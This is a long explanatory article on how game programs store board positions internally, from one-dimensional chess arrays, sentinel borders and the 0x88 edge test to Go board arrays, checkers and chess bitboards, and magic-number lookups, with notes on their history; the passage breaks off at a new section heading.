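# How programs encode the tasks they work on: one-dimensional chessboards and other internal representations that hide a task's structure

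## The board, the memory and the mapping between them

A program that works on a task must store the task's state in memory. For a chess program, the state is the position, which includes where each piece stands, whose turn it is, and a few less visible facts. An encoding is the rule that assigns a state of the machine to each position, and programmers can choose from many. They have stored the chessboard as a grid, as a single row of 64 numbers, and as a set of long binary numbers, and programs that use different encodings can play exactly the same moves.

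Chess is a convenient case because its rules define the task completely, so anyone can check whether two differently built programs are doing the same task. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose the game because its moves and goal are sharply defined and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine. His paper also contains one of the plainest descriptions of how to represent a board in a computer.

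### Memory is a row of cells

The smallest unit of computer memory is the bit, which is either 0 or 1. Memory groups bits into cells, usually of eight bits (a byte), and each cell has a number, its address. The processor handles bits in larger groups of fixed size, called machine words, which are 64 bits long on most current computers. Shannon described memory as a set of "boxes", each with a "box number" and room for a number of perhaps ten digits. The order "A 372, 451, 133" meant that the computer should add the contents of boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133.

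This arrangement is one-dimensional. Box 372 is between boxes 371 and 373, with no box above or below it.

Programmers can still write as if there were a grid. Most programming languages offer arrays, collections of same-sized items that a program picks out by number, and a two-dimensional array takes two such numbers, one for the row and one for the column. The machine then has to turn the pair into a single address. According to NumPy's *The N-dimensional array (ndarray)*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, a segment of memory is "inherently 1-dimensional", and an array consists of such a segment plus an indexing scheme. The scheme multiplies each index by a fixed step, called a stride, and adds up the results:

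offset = (row stride × row) + (column stride × column)

A program can store an 8 × 8 board row after row, with one byte per square. The row stride is then 8 and the column stride is 1, so the square in row 4, column 3 is 8 × 4 + 3 = 35 bytes from the start. If the program stores the board column after column instead, the strides swap and the same square is 4 + 8 × 3 = 28 bytes from the start.

The grid exists only in the rule that maps rows and columns to positions in memory. NumPy can transpose an array, so that its rows become columns, without moving any numbers in memory, because it returns a new view of the same data. It can also reshape an 8 × 8 array into a 4 × 16 one with the same contents. A 4 × 16 table is useless for chess, but it describes 64 cells in a row as well as an 8 × 8 board does.

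### Numbering the squares

Many chess programmers number the squares directly instead of using a pair of indices. The Chess Programming Wiki's *8x8 Board* describes the one-dimensional array, indexed from 0 to 63, as the more common choice.

Chess players call the eight columns of the board files, lettered a to h from White's left, and the eight rows ranks, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. If both counts start from 0, so that file a is 0 and rank 1 is 0, the number of a square is

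index = 8 × rank + file

which lays the numbers out like this:

```
8 |  56  57  58  59  60  61  62  63
7 |  48  49  50  51  52  53  54  55
6 |  40  41  42  43  44  45  46  47
5 |  32  33  34  35  36  37  38  39
4 |  24  25  26  27  28  29  30  31
3 |  16  17  18  19  20  21  22  23
2 |   8   9  10  11  12  13  14  15
1 |   0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
      a   b   c   d   e   f   g   h
```

The square d5 has file 3 and rank 4, so its index is 8 × 4 + 3 = 35. Dividing the index by 8 gives the rank as the quotient and the file as the remainder. This takes almost no computation in binary, because 8 is a power of two. In six bits, 35 is 100011; the first three bits (100) make 4 and the last three (011) make 3. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine (a program that chooses moves), gets the rank by dropping the last three bits and the file by keeping only those bits.

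The program moves a piece by adding a fixed number to its index for each step. A step north, away from White, raises the rank by one and the index by 8. A step east adds 1. Steps south and west subtract the same amounts, and a diagonal step combines two of these, so north-east is +9 and north-west is +7. A rook moving north from d5 passes through 43, 51 and 59, and the program never has to work out its rank or file.

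This works until a piece reaches the edge. The square h1 has index 7. Adding 1 for a step east gives 8, which is a2, on the far side of the board and one rank up. *Review of different board representations in computer chess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes this problem in an engine rebuilt around a 64-cell row. It also describes a worse one at h7, where a step north-east gives 64, one past the last cell, and a program that tries to read there can crash.

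Of the 63 pairs of consecutive numbers between 0 and 63, 56 represent neighbouring squares. The other seven (7 and 8, 15 and 16, and so on up to 55 and 56) represent squares on opposite edges of the board. The difference is 1 in every pair, so nobody could find the edges from the numbers alone. The code has to supply the fact that a rank ends after eight squares. Shannon's routine for the bishop keeps the two coordinates and includes an instruction for the case where the next square "does not exist". The Lichess author instead put a test before the moves. Other programmers add spare cells around the board, so that a piece leaving it reaches a marker.

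### Other numberings, same game

The formula above is a convention. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Square Mapping Considerations* sets beside it a rival that runs up the files first:

index = 8 × file + rank

Now north is +1 and east is +8, and the misleading pair 7 and 8 stands for a8 and b1. This numbering makes pawn moves slightly easier to handle. Only steps off the top or bottom of a file wrap round, and a pawn never makes one because it turns into another piece when it reaches the last rank. A pawn capture off the side of the board gives a number below 0 or above 63, which is easy to discard.

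A programmer can also start numbering from any of the four corners and multiply either coordinate by eight, which gives eight orderly numberings. Any other one-to-one assignment of the numbers 0 to 63 to the squares would also work if the program had a table listing the neighbours of each square.

People who write engines tend to be relaxed about how the squares are numbered. On the programmers' forum TalkChess, MOBMAT (2020), in *Bit Board Orientation*, reported having started the count both at a1 and at a8, with no apparent difference as long as the values used to generate moves matched the numbering. Another contributor, Tord, called the numbering a "low-level implementation detail" that is invisible in the higher-level parts of the code. A third numbers the squares relative to each player, so that square 0 is a8 for White and a1 for Black. These are programmers' recollections, and nobody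 in the thread offers a measurement, but renumbering the squares does not change which legal moves a program generates if the steps and edge checks are changed to match.

The task structure is the set of relations that matter to the game, such as h1 being next to g1 but not a2, or bishops attacking along diagonals. The data layout is the arrangement of the program's data in cells and bits. The encoding is the rule that connects the two by assigning internal states to states of the task. Two programs can share a layout but use different encodings. If both use 64 consecutive bytes, but one starts from a1 and the other from a8, anyone who reads the second program's memory by the first program's rule will see the board upside down. Replacing one encoding with another while the task stays the same has no established name, but "representation shift" describes it well enough.

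### What a position contains

The index identifies the square, and the number stored there identifies the piece on it, if any. In Shannon's scheme, 0 is an empty square, 1 to 6 are the white pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, and −1 to −6 are the black pieces in the same order. White's back rank at the start of a game is therefore 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 2, 4. Each square has 13 possible values, which fit in four bits, so the board takes 64 × 4 = 256 bits. Shannon knew a tighter packing was possible but kept this one because it was convenient for calculation.

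Those 64 numbers don't fully specify a chess position. Suppose White has a pawn on e5 and Black has one beside it on d5. If the black pawn has just arrived from d7 in a double step, White may capture it "en passant", moving to d6 as though the black pawn had advanced only one square. If it came from d6, White may not. The board looks the same in both cases, but the legal moves differ.

The lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a course on programming board games, put the requirement well: a program needs all the relevant information, which is more than the visible information. Under the current Laws of Chess, from the international federation FIDE (2022), the invisible part comes to this:

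- The side to move.
- Castling rights. Castling is a joint move of king and rook, and a player loses the right to it once the king has moved, even if the king later walks back to its original square. Moving a rook forfeits castling with that rook.
- Whether an en passant capture is available. The chance lasts for one move.
- The number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw after 50 by each side, and at 75 the game is drawn automatically.
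- Enough of the game's history to detect repetition. A player can claim a draw when a position appears for the third time, and the fifth appearance ends the game.

Repetition is the awkward item, since it concerns earlier positions as well as the present one. Shannon's own list covers the other four and sets repetition aside "for simplicity". The standard way to write down a position as text leaves it out too. That standard is the subject of the Chess Programming Wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation*, and after White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares it gives this line:

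```
rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1
```

The first field lists the pieces from rank 8 downwards, with capitals for White and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move (b for Black), the four castling rights, the square that the pawn skipped, the number of half-moves since a capture or pawn move, and the current move number. Two games can reach the same line of text through different sequences of moves, and a player may be able to claim a draw in only one of them.

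Programs differ in where they store facts about a position other than where the pieces stand. Scid, a chess database, uses a row of 66 cells, with 64 for the squares, one for the side to move, and one for the marker that ends a text string. The marker lets ordinary text functions compare two boards. Stockfish keeps the castling rights, the move counter and the en passant square in a separate record. Someone who searches either program's memory for "the board" may therefore find only part of the position.

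### Encodings that nobody wrote down

In all these cases a person chose the encoding and wrote it into the source code. A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large table of numbers, the weights. The position enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output, for example a score for each possible move. The numbers that the units compute are the network's activations. They change with every position, while the weights of a finished network stay fixed. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples to improve the final output. Nobody has to reserve an activation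 for d5 in the middle layers, and there may not be one. Information about a single square can be spread across hundreds of activations and mixed with information about other squares.

Programs that encode the chessboard differently can choose the same move in every position. One might number the squares along the ranks, another might number them up the files, and a third might be a neural network. An opponent who sees only the moves has no obvious way to tell them apart. An engineer who can read the memory has more evidence, but still sees only a row of numbers, in which cells 7 and 8 may stand for neighbouring squares, opposite edges of the board, or nothing a chess player would recognise.

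## Chess and Go boards stored in a single row

A program that numbers the squares needs one number to find a square, instead of the two a grid needs. This saves a little work at every lookup. Zieliński (1976) observed in *Arrays for Programming Chess* that changing only the data structures is often enough to save time. But a row of 64 cells does not mark the edges of the board, and one-dimensional boards differ mostly in how they restore this information with little extra computation.

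### Moves as additions

On the 64-cell board, a rook moves in fixed steps of +8, −8, +1 or −1, called offsets. To find its moves, the program adds one offset to the rook's square and checks the cell it reaches. If the cell is empty, the program records a move and adds the same offset again. If the cell holds an enemy piece, the program records a capture and goes on to the next offset. If it holds a friendly piece, the program goes on to the next offset without recording a move.

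A knight makes a single jump, so finding its moves takes eight additions and no loop. Moving two ranks up and one file to the right adds 2 × 8 + 1 = 17, and the eight offsets are ±6, ±10, ±15 and ±17. From d5, which is 35, the knight can go up the board to 41 (b6), 45 (f6), 50 (c7) and 52 (e7), or down to 29 (f4), 25 (b4), 20 (e3) and 18 (c3).

Programmers call the error at the sides of the board wraparound. A rook moving east from d5 reaches h5 (39), then a6 (40), and on an otherwise empty board it continues to h8. Adding 6 to the position of a knight on a1 moves it to g1, six squares along the same rank.

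Checking that the result lies between 0 and 63 catches only moves off the top and bottom of the board. A knight on an empty board has 336 legal moves, counted across all 64 starting squares. A program with only that check generates 416, of which 80 are impossible. It could also check the file before every step, but this takes time in the part of the program that runs most often. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, boards with spare cells are more common than the plain 64-cell board for this reason.

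### A border of sentinels

One repair is to surround the squares with extra cells that hold a value no piece uses. Such a cell is a sentinel. The usual version for chess has twelve rows of ten cells, still stored one after another in memory:

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
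#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

Of the 120 cells, 56 are sentinels. If the count starts at the bottom left, a1 is cell 21 and the index of any square is 21 + 10 × rank + file, with rank and file counted from 0. North is now +10, so the rook's offsets are ±1 and ±10 and the knight's are ±8, ±12, ±19 and ±21. A rook on h1 (28) that steps east reaches 29, which is a sentinel, and the program stops there. The program has to read that cell anyway to check for a piece, so the edge test adds very little work.

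The border has two rows at the top and bottom because a knight can jump two ranks. A knight's jump of −21 from a1 (cell 21) leads to cell 0, the first in the array, and a jump of +21 from h8 (cell 98) leads to cell 119, the last. The 10 × 10 board in UC Irvine's notes has only one border row at the top and bottom. If a program stored that board as one row of 100 cells, the same jump from a1 (cell 11) would give −10, which is outside the array.

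One column on each side is enough, though, because the right-hand border of one row is next to the left-hand border of the next in memory. A piece that overshoots by two files therefore still lands on a sentinel. For example, jumping two files east and one rank north from h1 wraps around to 28 + 12 = 40, which is the left-hand border cell of rank 3, not a playable square.

The Chess Programming Wiki's *10x12 Board* reproduces the board from Sargon, a 1978 program by Dan and Kathe Spracklen. Sargon fills the border with the byte FF, which is eight 1s in binary. White's back rank is 04 02 03 05 06 03 02 04, the same codes Shannon used. Sargon marks a black piece by setting the byte's highest bit, where Shannon used a minus sign.

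Tom Kerrigan's TSCP, a small program that many people learn from, stores the pieces in 64-cell arrays with no border. It checks each step with two fixed tables instead, which adds two lookups per step. The squares are numbered from 0 at a8, so a4 is 32, and subtracting 1 for a step west would give 31, which is h5. To avoid this error, the program looks up 32 in the first table and gets 61, the position of a4 on a 10 × 12 board. It then subtracts 1 and looks up cell 60 in the second table, where −1 means the step leaves the board. If the step were legal, that cell would hold the number of the new square, from 0 to 63.

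Kerrigan named the second table "mailbox" because it looks like one, and he credits the name to Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz. Programmers have since used the word for padded boards in general. Harm Geert Muller, another chess programmer, has argued that it covers any board with one cell per square, with or without a border.

### A spare bit beside each coordinate

The other repair changes the numbering so that the index itself shows when a piece has left the board. It stretches each rank to 16 cells and uses only the first eight:

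index = 16 × rank + file

The array now has 128 cells. In binary, the first four bits of the index hold the rank and the last four hold the file. Ranks and files run from 0 to 7 and need three bits each, so the index of every square on the board has the form 0rrr0ccc, with a 0 in front of each coordinate. A step off the board changes one of those 0s to a 1.

The number with 1s in exactly those places is 10001000. That is 136 in decimal and 88 in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation in which each digit stands for four bits. In the programming language C, hexadecimal numbers start with "0x", and so the method has the name 0x88. To test a destination, the program takes its bitwise AND with 0x88. The AND of two binary numbers has a 1 only where both of them do, so any result other than zero means that the piece has left the board. Here is a step east from d5, followed by one from h1:

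```
d5            0100 0011    67
one east      0100 0100    68, which is e5
0x88          1000 1000
AND           0000 0000    zero: on the board

h1            0000 0111    7
one east      0000 1000    8
0x88          1000 1000
AND           0000 1000    not zero: off the board
```

The same test works on the other edges. A step west from a2 (16) gives 15, or 0000 1111, which has the file's spare bit set. A step north from d8 (115) gives 131, or 1000 0011, which has the rank's spare bit set. A step south from a1 (0) gives −16, which a single byte stores as 1111 0000, so the rank's spare bit is set again. The test also works for knights, whose offsets are ±14, ±18, ±31 and ±33, because a jump of two files is too short to cross the eight unused cells into the next rank.

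This test isn't obviously faster than a border. David Kittinger, who programmed dedicated chess computers, recalled that many of them took longer to read memory than to test a number already in the processor, which favours 0x88. But as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Vector Attacks* points out, a program that finds a destination on the board usually has to read that cell next to see what is on it. With a border of sentinels, the same read also shows whether the destination is on the board. Neither argument is backed by a measurement, and which method is faster presumably depends on the machine.

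Kittinger, posting on TalkChess as DaveKitt, described putting a second board in the unused half of the array, so that the two boards together filled 128 bytes (*Re: Hello all*).

### What the difference between two squares fixes

In *Re: 0x88 board representation*, Bruce Moreland (2000) wrote that 0x88 was probably more useful for finding the relative position of two squares, by subtracting one square's number from the other's, than for its edge test.

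With 64 cells, the difference between two squares' indices doesn't always determine how the squares are related. The squares a1 (0) and h1 (7) differ by 7 and are at opposite ends of a rank, but h1 and g2 (14) also differ by 7 and touch diagonally. On the 0x88 board, a1 and h1 still differ by 7, but g2 is now 22, so it differs from h1 by 15, which is not possible for two squares on the same rank.

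The reason is in the formula. On a board whose rows are *w* cells long,

difference = *w* × (ranks apart) + (files apart)

The number of files apart runs from −7 to 7, so the file terms of two displacements can differ by at most 14. Their rank terms differ by a multiple of *w*. If *w* is 15 or more, a change in files can't cancel a change in ranks, so each difference between cell numbers identifies one direction and one distance. If *w* is 8, different displacements can give the same difference. For example, "no ranks up, seven files right" and "one rank up, one file left" both give 7. A chessboard has 15 × 15 = 225 possible displacements, but the 64-cell numbering has only 127 possible differences, from −63 to 63.

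Suppose a program has to determine whether a queen on f3 attacks a king on d1. In 0x88 numbering f3 is 37 and d1 is 3, so the difference is 34, or two ranks and two files. In Moreland's scheme the program looks up 34 in a prepared table, which shows that a queen or a bishop could attack along that line. A second table gives the step from the queen towards the king, −17. Adding it once gives 20, which is e2. If e2 is empty, the next step reaches d1, so the queen attacks the king. If the first table had shown no possible attack, the program could have stopped there without checking the board.

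Valid 0x88 indices run from 0 to 119, so their differences run from −119 to 119. The Chess Programming Wiki's *0x88* adds 119 to each difference so that none is negative, and rounds the lookup table up from 239 entries to 240. A program with the 64-cell numbering can precompute the same facts, but it has to index them by both squares, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

Paul Wiereyn used such differences in a 1985 program for solving chess problems to find pinned pieces (pieces that would expose their own king if they left the line they stand on). For a rook on d5 and a king on f5, he writes the difference as 45 − 65 = E0 in hexadecimal. The first digit of each square's number is evidently the file and the second the rank, the reverse of Moreland's order. The table entry for E0 is F0, which is −16 as a signed byte and means due west. In Moreland's numbering, a step west is −1. The table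 works equally well with either order, provided the program uses the same one throughout.

A 10 × 12 board doesn't have this property because its rows are only ten cells long, so some programmers widened it. Fritz Reul used a 15 × 12 board in his 2009 doctoral thesis, and others have used 16 × 12. These wider boards have both a sentinel border and unique differences. According to the wiki, they seem slightly more efficient than 0x88 alone.

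### An uncertain history

Nobody seems to know who invented the 0x88 method. Moreland heard about it from Kittinger at the 1995 world computer chess championship in Hong Kong but forgot what Kittinger had called it. He then explained it online so often that people named it after the constant in the code.

Kittinger had heard about it at an earlier championship, in Travemünde, from someone who attributed it to Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world chess champion, and to the Soviet program Kaissa. Kittinger later met Botvinnik in a lift and asked him, but one of Botvinnik's handlers requested that he not ask questions. In 2012 Kittinger acknowledged that the method "maybe predated Kaissa". Botvinnik proposed tables of 15 × 15 entries for his own program, Pioneer, with one entry for each possible displacement. These tables are similar to the difference table and might explain how his name became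 attached to the whole method, but they are not evidence that he used the edge test.

Hyatt gave a different account. He said he first saw 0x88 around 1970 in a program called Coko, and used it in Cray Blitz before switching in 1982 or 1983 to bitboards, which store one bit per square. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Coko* confirms that Coko was competing by 1970. However, the wiki also reproduces a figure from the programmers' 1973 paper that shows a row of cells with border squares, in the 10 × 12 arrangement. Hyatt may have seen an earlier version, or he may have misremembered almost thirty years later.

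Source code is better evidence than these recollections. Jan Kuipers published a program in a Dutch magazine in June 1981 that tests a square against hexadecimal 88, in an instruction with the comment "OFF BOARD?". An older example is in Micro-Ware's *MICROCHESS*, the manual and listing for a program by Peter Jennings. The routine that computes a destination adds the offset, ANDs the result with 88 and jumps to "ILLEGAL" if the answer isn't zero. A comment thanks Jim Butterfield for writing this version of the routine. The listing has a 1976 copyright, the Computer History Museum's *Microchess source code* (1976) gives the same year, and Jennings (2006), in *Microchess for the Kim-1*, dates the first shipment to December 18, 1976. So the test was in use by about the end of 1976, and perhaps several years earlier.

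Microchess ran on a hobbyist's computer with about one kilobyte of memory. Instead of a 128-cell board, it stores 32 bytes, one for each piece, containing the number of the piece's square. To find out whether a square is empty, it searches all 32 bytes. The 0x88 numbering is still useful because the edge test needs only the number of the destination. When a piece is captured, the program sets its square to CC (1100 1100 in binary). Any move from there produces another number whose top bit is 1, so the edge test rejects it, and the program needs no separate check for captured pieces when it generates moves.

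The method has lasted. pkg.go.dev's *chess* (2025), a code library translated from the JavaScript library chess.js, still represents the game this way.

### The same idea on a Go board

The spare bit works in chess because the board is eight squares wide and 8 is a power of two. A full-sized Go board has 19 lines each way. Counting from 0, the last column is number 18, or 10010 in binary. The next number is 10011, which has no extra bit to mark the edge. Two well-documented Go programs use sentinels instead.

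Go players place stones on the intersections of the lines, called points, and capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Stones never move, but the program constantly needs the neighbours of a point. GNU Go, a free program with a detailed manual, stores the board as a single row and finds the neighbours by addition. Its code converts between coordinates and index with three macros, which are named formulas that the programmer can use anywhere in the code. For a 19 × 19 board they come to this, with *i* as the row, counted from 0 at the top, and *j* as the column, counted from 0 at the left:

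```
POS(i, j)  =  21 + 20 × i + j
I(pos)     =  (pos ÷ 20, dropping the remainder) − 1
J(pos)     =  (remainder of pos ÷ 20) − 1
```

The point in row 3, column 5 has the index 21 + 60 + 5 = 86. Dividing 86 by 20 gives 4 with remainder 6, and subtracting 1 from each gives row 3 and column 5.

Each row takes 20 cells, for 19 points and a single border cell. The first two rows look like this in memory, with # for the border:

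```
20#  21 22 23 ... 39  40#  41 42 43 ... 59  60#
```

Cell 40 is both the right-hand border of the first row and the left-hand border of the second. One border cell between rows is enough because a Go program mostly checks points one step away, whereas a chess knight's two-file jump could pass over a single cell. One border row at the top and bottom is enough for the same reason. The whole array has 421 cells for 361 points. Cell 420, the last, is needed only because the bottom right corner (399) has a diagonal neighbour at 399 + 21. Border cells hold a value named GRAY. For a smaller game, such as 9 × 9, the program also marks the unused part of the big board GRAY, and the offsets stay the same.

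GNU Go's manual claims a "significant performance advantage" for the single row but gives no figures. It explains that a position on the board takes one variable, so many functions need fewer arguments, and that one calculation often replaces two. For example, a programmer can write the point to the upper right of *pos* as NORTH(EAST(*pos*)) instead of (*i*+1, *j*−1).

The manual's example appears to contain a mistake. EAST adds 1 to the index, which raises *j* by one, and NORTH subtracts 20, which lowers *i* by one, so the upper right point is (*i*−1, *j*+1). From 86, the macros lead to 67, which is row 2, column 6. The manual's pair leads to 105, the point to the lower left at row 4, column 4. GNU Go's source file *board.h* matches the macros. It defines the north-east neighbour as *pos* − 20 + 1 on the full board and lists its coordinate changes as −1 and +1. The mistake is only in the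 manual and does not affect how the program plays.

The mistake is easy to make because the letters *i* and *j* have no fixed meaning. Rockbox, free software for portable music players, includes a Go program in which *i* is the column and *j* is the row, and there (*i*+1, *j*−1) really is the upper right. Whoever wrote the sentence in GNU Go's manual may have had that order in mind, though nothing in the manual shows it. The manual does warn that the coordinates (−1, −1), which stand for a pass, convert to index 0 and not to the −1 a programmer might expect.

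The University of Alberta's *Board Representation* (2010) describes the board in Fuego, another open-source Go program. For a 19-line board, Fuego also uses rows of 20 cells, and its points have the same index numbers as GNU Go's, from 21 to 39, 41 to 59, and so on up to 381 to 399. But Fuego counts from the bottom, so index 21 is the lower left corner in Fuego and the upper left in GNU Go. A step north adds 20 to the index in Fuego and subtracts 20 in GNU Go. Someone who read Fuego's array by GNU Go's rule would see the board upside down, as with the chess programs that count from a1 and from a8. In chess the error would soon be noticeable because the pawns would move backwards. It would be harder to notice in Go, because a position turned upside down has the same groups, empty neighbours and captures.

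## Positions stored as bit patterns, hash keys and feature lists

A board stored in a single row still has one cell for every square, so printing the cells eight to a line gives a recognisable chess position. Other encodings make the board much harder to see. They spread the pieces over several binary numbers, reduce the whole position to one number that looks random, or describe it with entries from a list of thousands of features. Each method makes some questions about the position quick to answer and others slow.

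### One bit for each square

Checkers uses only the 32 dark squares of the board. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by Arthur Samuel of IBM, describes a program that played the game on an IBM 704, a computer with 36-bit words. Samuel gave each playing square one bit in a word, and a 1 meant that a piece stood there. The program used four words for each position because one word can't also record whose piece it is, or whether it is a man, which moves only forwards, or a king, which moves both ways.

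Samuel grouped the pieces by whether their side was to move and which way they could go. The word FA ("forward active") marks the pieces of the side to move that can go up the board, and BA marks those that can go down it. FP and BP do the same for the other side. If Black is to move, FA contains all of Black's pieces and BA only the kings. If White is to move, FA contains only White's kings, because White's men go down the board.

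He left bits 9, 18 and 27 unused. Seen from Black's side, the squares then have these numbers:

```
   35  34  33  32
 31  30  29  28
   26  25  24  23
 22  21  20  19
   17  16  15  14
 13  12  11  10
    8   7   6   5
  4   3   2   1
```

From every square, a step forward to the right adds 4 to a piece's position and a step forward to the left adds 5. A piece that steps off the board, either left from 4 or right from 5, lands on 9, an unused bit. The unused bits act as sentinels because the program never marks them as empty squares.

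The program needs four instructions to find every piece that can step forward to the right, and they take the same time for one piece as for twelve. It loads a word that marks the empty squares, shifts it by four places, ANDs it with FA and stores the result. If square 10 is empty, for example, its 1 moves to position 6 and remains after the AND only if square 6 holds a piece that can move up the board.

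Counting the pieces was slower than finding the moves. Samuel's routine for counting the 1s in a word took 16 instructions and 408 microseconds, even with a 256-word table. At the same average speed, the four instructions for the moves would take about 100 microseconds. A person looking at the board would probably find it easier to count the pieces than to find the moves.

Samuel's program also learned by saving positions and their scores on magnetic tape. If White was to move, it first swapped the colours and turned the board around, so that every saved position had Black to move. Half a turn takes square *n* to 36 − *n*, so it reverses the order of bits 1 to 35 in each word. Samuel reported that this cut the number of positions to save by nearly a factor of two. The reduction was presumably less than twofold because the program didn't always encounter both versions of a position. When only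 kings were left, the program could also reflect the board about its diagonals, for a possible fourfold reduction.

The tape stored positions in a more compact form than the one used for play, with two words for a position without kings and three for a position with them. Finding a saved score took 2.3 milliseconds, while scoring the position afresh with a simple formula took 2.4. The saved score was more useful because it already included the results of looking several moves ahead. Because of the rewriting, a record no longer showed which player had been Black.

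### Rearranging the same 32 bits

A 32-bit word has no room for Samuel's spare bits. Jonathan Kreuzer's *Checker Bitboards Tutorial* describes the square numbering in his own program, where a step of 4 goes right from one row and left from the next. The program therefore needs shifts of 3, 4 and 5. It combines some of them with a mask, a fixed word that has 1s only on the squares where the shift gives a real move.

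Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program Kingsrow, told Kreuzer about a numbering that he had learned from another programmer, Thotsaphon Thanatipanonda. Its bottom three rows are:

```
 26  20  14   8
   19  13   7   1
 18  12   6   0
```

In this numbering, a step forward to the left is always a rotation by 7 bits, and a step forward to the right is a rotation by 1. A rotation is a shift in which the bits that fall off one end come back at the other. The same two steps determine the numbers on the rest of the board, with 0 following 31. The program no longer has to treat odd and even rows differently, but it still needs masks at the sides. For example, square 18 is on the left edge, and without a mask, adding 7 would move a piece from there to square 25, in the opposite corner of the board.

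Gilbert found the scrambled numbering attractive but kept his old layout. Kingsrow reads bits 0 to 7 as a single number to look up a score for Black's back ranks, which works because neighbouring squares have neighbouring bits. The scrambled numbering would make that lookup less efficient. Gilbert had also already written and tested too much code to want to change it.

### Sixty-four bits for a chessboard

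A 64-bit word has exactly one bit for each square of a chessboard. Chess programs in the Soviet Union and the United States were using words this way, as bitboards, by the early 1970s. A common scheme has one bitboard for each of the six kinds of piece and one for each colour, with bit 0 for a1 and bit 63 for h8. To find the white knights, the program ANDs the knight bitboard with the white bitboard.

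Suppose White has pawns on a4, d4 and h4, which are bits 24, 27 and 31. A pawn captures one square diagonally forwards, and a step to the north-east adds 9. The program finds all the squares that the pawns attack in that direction with one shift and one mask. Only ranks 4 to 6 appear here, with dots for 0s:

```
    white pawns        shifted 9 places   after the mask
6   . . . . . . . .    1 . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
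5   . . . . . . . .    . 1 . . 1 . . .    . 1 . . 1 . . .
4   1 . . 1 . . . 1    . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
    a b c d e f g h    a b c d e f g h    a b c d e f g h
```

The shift moves the h4 pawn's bit to 40, which is a6. The same wraparound occurs in the 64-cell row. The mask has a 1 on every square outside the a-file, so ANDing with it removes the false attack. ANDing the result with the black pieces leaves only the captures that White can make.

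Finding knight and king moves takes even less work. A knight on d5 attacks the same eight squares wherever the other pieces are, so the program can prepare a table of 64 bitboards, one for each starting square, and look up the attacked squares. It then removes the squares that its own pieces occupy.

To find out what stands on a given square, a program with only bitboards has to test the same bit in one word after another until it finds a 1, whereas a program with one cell per square reads the cell. Stockfish avoids this search by keeping an ordinary array of 64 cells beside its bitboards.

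### Rooks, bishops and magic numbers

A rook's moves depend on the pieces in its way, and checking each line one square at a time loses most of the advantage of bitboards. For moves along a rank, the program can use a quick table lookup instead. The eight squares of a rank are consecutive bits, so the program can extract them from the bitboard of occupied squares as a number from 0 to 255. It then uses that number and the rook's file to find the moves in a precomputed table.

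Neighboring squares on a file are eight bits apart, and those on a diagonal are seven or nine apart, so the bits for these lines are not consecutive. In the mid-1990s Robert Hyatt solved this with rotated bitboards, which are extra copies of the board of occupied squares, each with the squares numbered differently. One copy puts the squares of each file next to each other, and two more do this for the diagonals. Any line is then a run of consecutive bits in either the original board or one of the copies, but the program has to update all four boards after every move.

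Magic bitboards, which came into use around 2006, need only the ordinary copy. They collect the scattered bits by multiplication. Here is how it works for a rook on a1, looking only up the a-file, with other pieces on a4 and a6:

1. Mask the blockers. The program ANDs the occupied squares with a mask for a2 to a7, which leaves bits 24 and 40. It ignores a8 because the rook's line ends there whether or not the square is empty.
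2. Multiply. The program multiplies the result by a constant, in this case 2^15 + 2^22 + 2^29 + 2^36 + 2^43 + 2^50.
3. Shift. The program moves the product 58 places to the right, which leaves only its top six bits.
4. Look up. The program uses those six bits as an index into a table of attacks.

Multiplying by a power of two shifts a binary number to the left, so the product is the sum of six shifted copies of the blockers. Bit 24 in one copy lands on 24 + 36 = 60, and bit 40 in another lands on 40 + 22 = 62. The other bits end up below 58, where the right shift discards them, or above 63, where they don't fit in the word. After the right shift, the two useful bits are bits 2 and 4, so the index is 4 + 16 = 20. Entry 20 of the table contains a2, a3 and a4, the squares the rook attacks. If White owns the piece on a4, the program then removes that square.

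This constant maps the squares from a2 to a7, in order, to the six index bits, so the table has 64 entries, many of them duplicates. For example, when the first blocker is on a4, the rook attacks the same three squares whatever stands on a5, a6 and a7, so eight entries contain the same answer.

A real program handles the rank and the file together. For a rook on d5 there are ten squares to check and 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of blockers. The rook can stop at three places to the north, four to the south, four to the east and three to the west, which makes only 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 different sets of attacked squares. There is no general formula for a good multiplier, so programmers find one by search:

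- The search program picks a random 64-bit number as a candidate.
- For each of the 1,024 patterns, it computes the index and writes the correct set of attacked squares into the table at that place.
- If the place already contains a different set, it rejects the candidate and starts again with another number. If the place contains the same set, the collision is harmless.

A candidate that works for all the patterns is a "magic number" for that square. The search finds one for a rook and one for a bishop on each of the 64 squares. It needs to run only once, because the programmer can copy the numbers into the engine's source code. Pradu Kannan published a more systematic search in 2007. If each square gets only as many entries as it has patterns, the tables contain 107,648 bitboards and take up about 860 kilobytes. Some newer processors have an instruction that collects the bits directly,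 without a multiplier.

The order of the entries depends on which multiplier the search happened to find. Two engines can store the same 144 answers for d5 in quite different orders, and neither order has an obvious connection to the layout of the board.

### A key with no geometry

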